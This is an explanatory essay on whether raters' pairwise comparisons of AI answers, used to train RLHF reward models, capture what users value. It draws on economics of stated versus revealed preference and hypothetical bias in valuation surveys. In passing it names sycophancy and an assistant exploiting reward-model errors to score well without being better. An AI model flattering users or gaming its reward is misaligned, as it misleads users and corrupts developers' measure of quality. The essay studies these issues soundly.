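# Do Pairwise Ratings of AI Answers Show What Users Value?

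## What does a pairwise comparison measure?

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rely partly on pairwise comparisons to train them and rank them against each other. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two AI answers to the same request and says which is better. Raters make these judgments for a developer or a researcher, usually for pay and usually about a request that somebody else wrote. Users make their own requests to the finished assistant and bear the consequences of its answers. A developer who trains on raters' choices assumes that those choices reflect what is good for users, which could be wrong even if every rater is honest and careful.

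Economists have long relied on a similar assumption, that people's survey answers show what they value. Some things people value, such as a cleaner river or a bus route that doesn't exist yet, have no market price, so economists ask people what they would pay for them or which of several options they would choose. Where possible, they then compare the answers with what people do when the choice is real. These comparisons are a natural place to look for evidence about raters, especially because the two fields use the same equation.

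### One rating task, start to finish

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early example that is still unusually well documented. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made it and includes excerpts from the raters' instructions and screenshots of the interface they used.

Each task begins with a request, usually one that an OpenAI customer had typed into a web page for trying out the company's models. One of the paper's examples, invented but realistic, is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Models write between four and nine answers to the request. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to rate the answers. A rater sees the request with one answer at a time, scores that answer from 1 to 7 for overall quality, and answers yes-or-no questions about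 it, such as whether it fails to follow the instruction, gives harmful advice or contains sexual content. After scoring every answer, the rater ranks them all from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties where two answers seemed about equally good.

In its instructions, OpenAI asked raters to favor answers that are helpful, truthful and harmless, and defined each term. Helpfulness, for instance, includes answering the question the person meant to ask and not rambling. When these qualities conflicted, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first while producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same rater could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders at the two stages. For borderline cases in the evaluations, OpenAI told raters to choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant helping them with the task.

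OpenAI reduced each ranking to pairs of answers, dropped the ties, and recorded each remaining pair in the training data as a request, a winner and a loser. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most of the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues put the agreement between raters at about 73%.

Newer versions of the task are more elaborate. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, contains more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Most of the requests came from logs of real conversations with chatbots, and two different models answered each one. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. Raters chose one of six ratings, from "Response 1 is much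 better" to "Response 2 is much better", and justified the choice in a sentence or two. They could also choose "Neither response is valid".

Three to five people judged each pair. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA then kept the three scores that agreed best. They discarded a pair if those three still differed too much or if any rater had marked it "Neither response is valid". The remaining scores agree very closely, which the team attributes partly to this filtering.

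### From choices to a trained assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people are predicted to prefer. No team of raters could read everything an assistant writes during training, so developers build a second model, called a reward model, that predicts how people would judge an answer and scores it in the raters' place.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the usual method. The developer takes an existing language model and replaces its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts this model until the preferred answers in the recorded pairs tend to get higher numbers than the ones they were compared with.

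Next, the assistant writes an answer to a request, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point. Without the penalty, it may drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes and score well without being any better. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on raters' rankings of answers to about 33,000 requests, then scored 256,000 answers in place of the raters.

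Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. A program can often check the answer to a maths problem or run code, and developers train directly on the result. For other tasks, an AI model can grade the answers. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that nobody outside the AI companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models.

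Developers still collect comparisons from people. In the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that paid workers help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and a summary of Gemini's training data from Google (2026) both list human-preference data among the training material. Wang and colleagues explain the continuing demand with the example of an engaging story, since no program can check whether its plot, pace and invention are good.

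Human choices also influence models through the AI graders. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write a grading checklist for each research question, with agreement with human preferences as the main reward. General checklists that people had written in advance picked the preferred report barely more often than chance. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained one model to write the criteria and another to apply them, both with the goal of reproducing the recorded choices in a set of pairs. Such a grader can be cheaper and faster than a human rater, but if the recorded choices don't reflect what users value, its grades probably won't either.

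Members of the public also compare answers on the website Arena, where they type in a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Arena tells visitors in *How It Works* that their votes shape its leaderboards and that it shares some of the feedback with model developers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 visitors had cast more than 10 million votes and the company had reached $100 million in annualized revenue from selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses.

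### The formula

Reward models and leaderboards mostly rest on one equation, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Each answer has a reward, r, and the probability that answer A beats answer B is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. It also works backwards. If 73% of raters choose A, the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27, which is 0.99, or about 1. (This 73% has nothing to do with InstructGPT's agreement rate. Two raters drawn at random from a crowd that splits 73 to 27 would agree only about 61% of the time.)

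With one rater per pair, nobody observes a split of 73 to 27, so the developer trains the reward model to make all the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the model gives the chosen answer a reward 1 point higher than the other answer's, it assigns that choice a probability of 0.73; if the reward is 1 point lower, the probability is 0.27 and training makes a larger correction. Similar answers get similar rewards, so training on thousands of single votes also produces estimates for pairs that no rater has seen.

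The idea behind the formula dates from the 1920s, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people choose as if each option had a utility made of two parts. One part is common to everybody, and the other is private to the person choosing and treated by the analyst as noise. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) gives a plain account of this "random utility" theory. If the utility of A is rA + eA and that of B is rB + eB, where r is the common part and e is the noise, the person chooses whichever is larger, so A wins when eB − eA is less than rA − rB. To turn that into a probability, the analyst has to assume a distribution for the noise. Thurstone assumed the normal bell curve. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) works through the alternative,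 a slightly lopsided curve named after Emil Gumbel, which gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula.

Economists use the same theory in discrete choice experiments, surveys that infer the weight of each feature from repeated choices between described options. A respondent might choose between phones that differ in brand, size, memory and price. The analyst writes each phone's utility as a weighted sum of its features and estimates the weights with the same logistic curve. In a reward model, the features are whatever the language model has computed about the text, but the statistics are otherwise nearly identical. Because the phones have prices, the economist can convert the weights into willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get something. This conversion isn't possible for a reward model, because answers in a rating task have no price and the reward has no unit that means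 anything outside the model.

The noise term also obscures what 73% means. Every rater may find the two answers close and lean towards A, or 73% of raters may be sure that A is better while the other 27% are just as sure of B. The formula returns a lead of 1 in both cases. When raters differ, fitting a single reward to all of them amounts to deciding whose preferences count, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, and the developer may not have noticed making that decision. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right for engineering purposes.

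### Adding a constant

Suppose answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B has a reward of 1. A should win 73% of the time. If we add 100 to both rewards, or subtract 50 from both, the difference is still 1 and A should still win 73% of the time. Liu and colleagues state the general result that comparisons can identify only differences in reward, not the level.

Later training does not fix this, because adding 100 to every answer's reward raises the average score of every version of the assistant that training could produce by 100, and the best version stays the same. Leaderboard operators also use this freedom to shift scores. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* explains that the site, under its former name, multiplied its estimates by 400 and added 1,000 before publishing them; the 1,000 only changes how the scores look.

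So a comparison doesn't measure whether either answer was worth having. For the person who has lost enthusiasm for their career, one pair of answers might contain two lists that would each help a great deal, and another might contain two lists of platitudes, one better written than the other. Raters could split 73 to 27 on both pairs, and the reward model would learn the same lead for the preferred answer from each. Lambert makes a related point about facts, that the chosen answer is often only the less incorrect of the two.

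Raters sometimes supply the missing information. InstructGPT's raters scored each answer from 1 to 7, but the reward model learned from the rankings. NVIDIA's raters could reject both answers, and the team removed those pairs before training. That may well be sensible if the aim is to collect pairs with a clear winner, but it left the reward model without the judgment closest to "this would have been no use to anyone."

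### Stated preferences, often on someone else's behalf

Economists distinguish between stated and revealed preferences. A stated preference is what a person says they would choose or value when asked. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what the person does when the choice has real consequences for them. For example, a commuter who buys a ticket and takes the train every morning reveals a preference. Discrete choice experiments usually collect stated preferences, as does contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for a described good, or whether they would pay a given price. The random utility formula can be fitted to either kind of data, so a good fit does not show which kind was used. The economist Daniel McFadden, for instance, fitted it to trips that people had actually made, and used the result to forecast demand for the San Francisco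 Bay Area's rail system before it opened.

A rater's click may not reveal a preference between the answers in the economist's sense, because the choice has very few consequences for the rater. Someone comparing two lists of career ideas for a rating task will not act on either and may not need career advice. The consequences that do exist come from the employer, so the choice may instead reveal a wish to keep the job. OpenAI selected its raters partly on how often their rankings matched those of its own researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75%, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were partly aligning the model to their own preferences.

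The rater also has to guess what somebody else would want. The request about careers includes no age, occupation or hint of what went wrong. InstructGPT's raters could not see where an answer would end up. The customer who sent a request was sometimes a business with its own users, and Ouyang and colleagues noted that those users' interests need not match the business's. When the instructions ask which answer *you* would rather receive, the rater has to imagine being someone they know only from one sentence.

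Raters who didn't write the request may still have some advantages over the user. A professional engineer may spot a bug that the user would have missed, and NVIDIA's raters could look up facts before choosing. Lambert also notes that the field hasn't settled whether the person who wrote the request should judge the answers at all. The worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Flattery might have less influence on a rater it isn't aimed at.

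Arena's voters write their own requests, so they don't have to guess what another person wants. Their votes are still closer to statements of preference than to purchases, because voters already have both answers and keep both however they vote.

The comparisons are still worth something, because surveys are often the only evidence available and people's answers to them are not random. But economists have repeatedly found hypothetical bias, meaning that people state different values or make different choices in a hypothetical setting than when the choice is real. Even a real choice is only one possible standard for what a user values. The rating task gives the developer a record that A looked better than B to a particular person, who was following particular instructions and had little at stake. That record does not show whether A also serves the user.

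## What would count as what a user really values?

Researchers must decide what counts as what a user values before they can measure how far raters' choices differ from it. Four standards are common: what the user chooses when the choice is real, how satisfied the user feels at the time, how things turn out for the user, and what the user would endorse on informed reflection. These standards often favor the same answer. For example, a correct reply to a question about a train time will probably meet all four. They are more likely to favor different answers when emotions are strong or when the downsides come later.

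### Ruth's resignation letter

Suppose Ruth has worked in a freight company's office for six years. One Thursday her manager blames her, in front of the team, for someone else's mistake. That evening she writes a furious resignation letter and asks an AI assistant whether to send it. An encouraging answer might tell her she has every right to be angry, sharpen her prose and urge her to send it. A cautious answer might agree that the manager behaved badly, suggest waiting until Monday, and mention that people who resign before the end of the month lose their annual bonus.

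Ruth gets the encouraging answer and sends the letter. Her job is at stake, so sending the letter is a revealed preference, and if we judge by choice, the encouraging answer served her well.

If we judge by satisfaction at the time, the encouraging answer probably wins again, since the cautious one would have irritated Ruth. But what satisfies her can differ from what she chooses to do. She might enjoy the encouraging answer, give it a thumbs-up, feel calmer because somebody seemed to take her side, and then go to bed without sending anything, as the cautious answer recommended.

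Now suppose that Ruth sends the letter, goes four months without a salary and ends up in a job that pays less. If we judge by outcomes, the cautious answer looks better only if she would have done better by waiting, which nobody can observe. She might have stayed and become ill from stress. Researchers can partly solve this problem by randomly giving large groups different advice and comparing the average outcomes, but they still have to decide which outcomes to count and how long to wait. A single outcome also depends on luck. If a competitor happens to hire Ruth the next morning at a higher salary, even a reckless letter will have turned out well.

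Under the standard of informed reflection, what Ruth really values is what she would endorse once she is calm and knows about the bonus and the job market. She might wish she had waited. She might also say that she had put up with the manager for too long and would make the same choice again, even after losing four months' pay. In that case she would endorse the encouraging answer, although the cautious one would have left her with more money.

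A paid rater who compares the two answers could be trying to predict any of these things, and the instructions may not specify which.

### Choice and preference

Economists have traditionally favored choice as the measure of what people value, and in one version of their theory a person's choice can't be wrong. *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) describes this version. If a person picks x and rejects y, the theorist declares that she prefers x, and then defines her utility as a number that is higher for whatever she prefers. Under these definitions, an egoist, an altruist and a militant all maximize their own utility if they choose consistently. On this view, if Ruth sends the letter, then sending it was in her interest, whatever happens to her afterwards.

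Sen objects that a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, and the chooser's own welfare may be only one. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, summarize the three motives Sen distinguished: self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Suppose Ruth's manager also bullies an apprentice. If watching this makes Ruth miserable and she leaves partly to feel better, she acts from sympathy. If she expects to be worse off after leaving, but leaves anyway because she thinks it wrong to stay, she acts from commitment. Her choice then shows something she values without showing what is good for her. An assistant that served her welfare might therefore give her different advice from one that served her values.

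Economists use a single ranking of options to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual behavior. Sen concludes, in a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". A reward model's reward is also a single ranking, and people use it in much the same way.

Checking whether choices are consistent is not enough to defend the theory. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something beyond the choices, such as the person's aims or norms. A dinner guest may take an apple when the bowl holds two but leave it when it is the last one. This looks inconsistent unless we know that the guest thinks it rude to take the last apple. Similarly, if Ruth resigns on Thursday and asks for her job back on Monday, she may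 have made a mistake, learned something or changed her mind, and we can't tell which from the two actions alone.

Sen also thought economists had been too quick to dismiss other evidence about preference and welfare. If he is right, low stakes alone are not enough reason to ignore pairwise comparisons.

### True preferences, and wanting to want

John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, proposed a way to keep preferences as the standard without accepting every choice. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences are the ones a person's behavior shows, even if they rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are the ones the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind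 suited to rational choice. Ruth did not meet any of these three conditions on Thursday evening.

Harsanyi did not mean that experts should decide what is good for her. He held that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for that person, and the corrections are supposed to leave them hers. (He did exclude some preferences, such as those that come from malice or envy, when adding up the good of society.)

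In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires, which can conflict in ways that more information would not resolve. When his unwilling addict takes the drug, he satisfies a craving that he would rather not act on. Ruth might know every fact about the job market and still want to send the letter, while wishing she were not someone who acts in a temper. Frankfurt's idea doesn't always favor caution, though. If she has spent years wishing she had the nerve to stand up to people, she wants to be moved by her desire to send the letter.

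Gary Watson, another philosopher, objected in 1975 that desires about desires are still only desires, so it is not obvious why they should decide what a person values. They may also make preferences unmeasurable, a worry that Lambert takes from the economist Albert Hirschman in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on RLHF. Research on AI has already found conflicts of this kind. Kirk, in *Putting the H Back in RLHF*, describes work on how people's stated preferences about AI systems' social abilities often conflict with those they reveal in use.

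### When choices mislead

Applying Harsanyi's distinction requires a practical way to tell which choices to distrust. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) contrast revealed preferences with "normative" preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They list five warning signs that the two may differ, drawn mostly from research on saving and investment. A difference is more likely when people accept a default without deciding, when the decision is complicated, when they have little experience of it, when somebody is marketing an option to them, and when costs and benefits arrive at different times.

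Defaults can strongly affect what people choose. At four companies where employees had to sign up for the retirement savings plan, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after starting work. When the same companies enrolled employees automatically and let them leave, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. The new default probably didn't change so many people's real interests.

Timing matters most for Ruth. Beshears and colleagues give an example of someone who counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. We can put their numbers into her case. Suppose that holding back tonight costs her 4 units of frustration now and brings 6 units of benefit next month. If we had asked her last week, both would have been in the future, and holding back would have been worth

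−(½ × 4) + (½ × 6) = +1,

so she would have planned to hold back. Tonight the frustration is immediate and only the benefit is halved:

−4 + (½ × 6) = −1,

so she sends the letter. Both decisions are hers, and the arithmetic can't tell us which one reflects her interests. As Beshears and colleagues acknowledge, that takes a further assumption about what matters.

Beshears and colleagues suggest six sources of evidence about people's real interests: statistical models that estimate errors and remove them, choices made without a default, the choices of experienced people, averages across many people, what people report about themselves, and the choices or advice of the well informed. For example, new credit card holders pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones, which suggests that most newcomers' fees are mistakes. They consider none of the six ideal and recommend using them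 together. Averages mislead when most people make the same error, and what people say about themselves can be unreliable. At one company, many employees said that they would raise their savings within two months, and almost none did.

They also suggest trusting choices more when people feel confident about them. That may work for choosing mutual funds, but it would work badly for Ruth, because she is rarely as confident about anything as she is on Thursday night.

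### Staying close to choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge welfare without guessing what lies behind a choice. They separate the options from the conditions under which a person chooses, such as the time of day or which option is the default. They treat one option as better for a person than another if, under all the conditions that count, she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice changes with those conditions, they leave the two unranked.

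Suppose Ruth would resign if she decided on Thursday and stay if she decided on Monday. Bernheim and Rangel's rule then doesn't settle whether she should resign. But suppose somebody also offers her a civil letter of resignation, and on either day she would never send the furious letter when she could send the civil one. Under the rule, the civil letter is then better for her than the furious one, and an assistant could act on that without taking a view on whether she should resign.

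Bernheim and Rangel prove that such rankings never form a cycle, and that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice that counts. The rankings therefore depend heavily on which choices count. Bernheim and Rangel would set aside choices in which the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left, see no traffic and step in front of a car coming from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that these visitors wanted to be hit. Ruth's choice looks similar, because she didn't know about the bonus.

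Her anger is harder to classify. Some people would trust her choice on Monday because she has regained her self-control. Others would trust her choice on Thursday because by Monday she may have forgotten how bad the job feels. Asking Ruth which choice she trusts doesn't help much, since she has to answer in one mood or the other. Bernheim and Rangel make this point about any choice between choices. They accept the ambiguity, which may be difficult for a developer who needs a score for every answer.

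### Is there a true preference underneath?

Harsanyi's approach assumes that a definite preference remains once the errors are gone. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt this in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that economists who try to remove the errors picture each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, but don't explain how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

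Their argument starts with a cafeteria example from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized "nudges". A customer called Joe picks whichever is at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. Thaler and Sunstein want the cafeteria's director to arrange the food so that Joe is better off by his own judgment. They take that judgment to be what he would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

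So Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these and is otherwise exactly like Joe. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still has to weigh health against enjoyment, and no known principle of rationality determines the weights. If his reasoning doesn't settle the choice, he may as well follow the slight pull towards whatever is at the front, as Joe does. He has made no error, and the director still doesn't know which food to put at the front.

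They also cite an experiment in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungry, picked more unhealthy snacks than those who chose after lunch, even for delivery at the same hour. It seems irrational for the time of choosing to matter, but we can't tell from that whether the apple or the Mars bar was the right choice. Similarly, even with perfect foresight, Ruth would still have to weigh four months' pay against her self-respect.

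One reply is that some mistakes are easy to identify without assuming an inner agent. Infante and colleagues accept this for household energy, where rival companies sell an identical product and customers confused by the tariffs often fail to find the cheapest. Everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. Likewise, if Ruth would have waited for her bonus in any mood had she known about it, then not knowing kept her from getting something she wanted. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends correcting preferences in this way, allows that sound reasoning may fail to rank some pairs of options. A few cases like SuperReasoner's therefore need not refute his position.

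Another reply is that the person who reflects can be real. We can give the actual Ruth the facts on Monday and ask what she prefers. She may form her preference while answering, so her answer doesn't prove that she held it on Thursday, but it is evidence of what she endorses.

Infante and colleagues offer their own compromise. A doctor who must treat an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. The doctor can reasonably make those answers consistent in order to reach a decision, without claiming to have discovered what the patient really wanted. Reward models are probably best understood the same way, as consistent summaries that developers impose on inconsistent judgments.

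The objection seems to succeed against the view that there is always a fact about what Ruth really wants, but it is much weaker against the claim that some of her choices were mistakes.

### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even a good account of people's preferences would be the wrong basis for AI systems. They say that people form preferences from reasons and values, and that some values have no common unit. A single reward for each answer implies an exchange rate between Ruth's security and her self-respect, and she may not have one. They also cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that makes it look even harder to infer preferences from behavior. The same behavior could come from a person who pursues her preferences or from one who systematically acts against hers, and favoring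 the simpler explanation is not enough to rule out the second.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people will trade one thing off against another. They propose judging a general assistant by the standards of its role, as agreed by the people it affects. On that view, whether Ruth would prefer the encouraging answer matters less than what an assistant owes someone in her position. That might include telling her about the bonus, not flattering her, and helping with the letter if she decides to send it.

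This approach is attractive, but somebody has to write the list, and people will disagree about it. Somebody also has to judge whether each answer lives up to it, so raters are still needed, though in a different role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that developers confuse judgments about a specific norm with people's overall preferences. For example, InstructGPT's raters were arguably applying OpenAI's rules when they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so their rankings may not have reflected anybody's preferences. Such judgments can be useful, but they are weaker evidence of what users want, which would still matter because it is hard to imagine a good assistant that ignored it.

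### Who may say that Ruth is wrong?

Every standard except choice allows an outsider to conclude that Ruth chose badly, which invites the charge of paternalism, especially when the outsider is a technology company. Thaler and Sunstein defend themselves by saying they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Infante and colleagues are suspicious of this phrase. A parent who rations a toddler's chocolate doesn't pretend that the toddler is mistaken about wanting it, but calling an adult's choice a mistake makes it easier to interfere while still claiming to respect the adult.

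Measuring what people value, however, doesn't interfere with their choices. A researcher can find that most people regret sending angry letters without stopping anyone from sending one. The developer's position is more awkward, because the assistant has to give Ruth some answer, and training it on thumbs-up ratings is also a decision about what counts as good for her. The cafeteria director likewise has to put something at the front. Developers can't avoid deciding what counts as good for users, but that doesn't give them any special authority to decide it.

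Beshears and colleagues think governments and employers should act like a doctor whose patient is free to ignore the advice. In their view, these institutions should advise people only when the different measures of people's interests tend to agree, and should never oblige anyone to obey. Where the measures conflict, the government should withdraw. This view supports telling Ruth about the bonus and leaving the decision to her, but it doesn't support refusing to edit her letter. Hausman and Welch, whom Infante and colleagues discuss, add that giving someone reasons respects her control over her own decision, while exploiting her psychological weaknesses does not, even for her own good.

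The comparison with a doctor makes AI companies look somewhat better than they are. Beshears and colleagues want to give extra weight to experts without conflicts of interest, and a company that earns money when Ruth comes back has one. That is a reason to be wary if the company claims to know her interests better than she does, and equally if it claims that she must value whatever keeps her coming back.

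Infante and colleagues point out that people who know their choices depend on circumstances may still want others to respect those choices. Ruth may insist on her right to resign in anger, and resent an assistant that acts on what she will want on Monday instead. Or she may have told the assistant in a calm moment to slow her down whenever she is furious, in which case doing so would hardly be paternalistic. Either way, Ruth has the best claim to decide, especially once she knows the facts. Other people have much less standing to tell her how much her self-respect is worth than to point out facts she has missed.

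### Which standard the evidence uses

Studies of hypothetical bias, and tests that compare discrete choice experiments with real decisions, use choice as their standard. They measure how far people misstate what they would do, but not whether doing it would be good for them. Other studies test whether raters agree with users, with each other or with their own earlier answers. These studies measure consistency, which is not one of the four standards because people can agree on a mistake.

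The thumbs-up, thumbs-down and other reactions that users give right after an answer mostly record how satisfied they were at the time. Clicks, time spent and return visits are choices, but each takes little effort and some are impulsive. Some experiments measure outcomes by following people after they have taken an assistant's advice. Surveys about what people regret, or how they would like to spend their time, come closest to informed reflection, but respondents may be no better informed than before, and their answers are also stated preferences.

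## How far do hypothetical valuations exceed what people really pay?

If people's choices are the standard for what they value, an economist can test a survey answer by asking for real payment. Researchers have run this test since the early 1970s, mostly on contingent valuation surveys, which ask people what they would pay. People usually say they would pay more than they do, but the size of the gap is uncertain, with published averages ranging from about a fifth more to about three times as much.

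### Paying for a place one will never visit

Suppose an interviewer visits a household in Ohio and spends about 20 minutes describing an oil spill in Alaska, the damage it did and a plan to prevent another. She then asks whether the household would vote for the plan if it meant a single extra tax payment of $30. Other households hear the same description with a different amount, and an economist looks at how support falls as the price rises. If 65% say yes at $10, 50% at $30 and 35% at $60, the median household would pay about $30.

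The percentages are invented, but the interview follows one that Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*. They needed a survey because some of the losses from a spill don't show up in any market. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) explain how these differ from market losses in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*. An economist can value a fisherman's loss by multiplying the missing catch by the price of fish, and a motel owner's by comparing the season's income with a normal year's. But somebody in Ohio who will never see Alaska may still care that its coast is clean. Economists call the value she places on the clean coast passive-use value. She doesn't buy anything or travel anywhere because of it, so they can't infer it from her behavior.

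Leaving it out amounts to valuing it at zero, which can make a large difference. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012) compares an estimated $4 million in lost recreation in the area of the spill with the survey's estimate that Americans would have paid about $3 billion to avoid the spill.

### The Exxon Valdez and the NOAA panel

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. That year, a US appeals court ruled that governments could claim compensation for lost passive-use value, the value people place on a resource they don't use themselves, if they could measure it reliably. Few people had tried to measure it before the spill. *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* (Desvousges, 2010) identifies only two nationally prominent earlier studies of changes in water quality, and neither dealt with a major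 oil spill at sea.

The state of Alaska paid for a new survey, which took 18 months to develop. Exxon settled without a trial, then held a conference to present the research it had sponsored for the case, which concluded overall that contingent valuation was unreliable. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write the rules for assessing damages from future spills, so it asked a panel of six, chaired by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, whether to allow the method.

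The panel advised researchers to interview people in person, put the question as a yes-or-no vote on a tax, describe the program accurately, and remind people of undamaged alternatives and of other things their money could buy. Respondents should be free not to answer, and the interviewer should ask them why they voted as they did. Researchers should also ask what people would pay to prevent damage, rather than how much compensation they would accept for it, because the second question tends to produce much larger figures. When unsure, researchers should generally choose the design that gives the lower value.

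Arrow and colleagues distrusted the question "What is the most you would pay?" People almost never price public goods in daily life, and they can name a large sum to make a point without having to pay it. In a yes-or-no vote on a stated amount, someone who wouldn't pay that amount has no strategic reason to say yes, though they might still want to please the interviewer.

The panel concluded that a survey of this quality could be the starting point for a court's assessment of damages. It still expected people to overstate what they would pay for both private and public goods.

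### Asking one group and charging another

In the basic experiment, researchers randomly divide people into two groups. One group says what it would pay for something, and the other really pays. Researchers measure the bias by dividing the average hypothetical value by the average real value. A ratio of 1 means no bias, and a ratio of 1.5 means people overstated what they would pay by 50%.

The real-payment condition must also give people a reason to bid honestly, since a buyer who hopes to haggle will name a low price. One solution is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who bids less than the good is worth to her may lose it at a price she would have paid, and someone who bids more may have to overpay, so the best bid is the good's true value to the bidder.

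Arrow and colleagues discuss a 1991 experiment involving two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn. John Duffield and David Patterson asked one sample whether they would donate to a conservation group to keep water flowing in the rivers, and gave another sample the chance to donate. More people were willing to donate when the money was hypothetical, but the average real donation was about as large as the average hypothetical one. In this case the bias seems to have come mainly from people who said they would donate but would have given nothing.

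Even for a simple product, researchers can disagree about whether survey answers match real purchases. A 1987 study compared survey answers about strawberries with real sales and found that they agreed. Critics later reanalyzed the data and found that the survey overestimated strawberry purchases by up to 50%.

### Threefold, twofold or a fifth

Economists have pooled these experiments in several meta-analyses, including an influential one by John List and Craig Gallet in 2001. Murphy, Allen and colleagues used stricter criteria in their 2005 paper, *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*. They included only studies that measured willingness to pay in money and used the same method for the hypothetical and real values, which reduced 59 candidate studies to 28.

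Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, dropped the same-method requirement and gathered far more studies. About half concerned private goods, such as food, and half public goods, such as a clean river, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, included only private goods and services.

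| Meta-analysis | Studies | Comparisons | Hypothetical value ÷ real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet (2001) | 29 | 58 | mean about 3 |
| Murphy and colleagues (2005) | 28 | 83 | mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Atozou and colleagues (2020) | 87 | 462 | mean 2.11, median 1.41 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) | 77 | 115 | average 1.21 |

A few very large ratios explain much of the disagreement. If five studies found ratios of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 9.0, we could report the mean, 2.84, and say that people overstate almost threefold, or report the median, 1.4, and say that they overstate by 40%. Dropping the last study as an outlier would lower the mean to 1.3.

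Extreme ratios also raised the average in the real data. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003) rechecked List and Gallet's figures for an early draft of their paper. One study supplied ratios of 28.20 and 25.79, which together add about 0.9 to an average over 58 comparisons. That study asked how much compensation people would accept, and it used an open question for the hypothetical values but an auction for the real ones, so the hypothetical setting may not have caused the whole gap. Schmidt and Bijmolt dropped two comparisons in which people had overstated their valuations about eightfold and ninefold. They also averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which reduces the influence of any extreme values that remain.

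The median is the better guide for a typical survey, whose valuations are closer to 40% too high than three times too high. But the extreme ratios are also real results. In Atozou and colleagues' data, one ratio in ten was above roughly 4, and someone who has only one survey can't easily tell whether it is one of those.

Even 40% is probably too low for an ordinary survey. More than a third of the ratios that Atozou and colleagues collected came from studies that tried to reduce the bias, for example by warning people about it beforehand. The median ratio was 1.08 in those studies and 1.58 in the rest.

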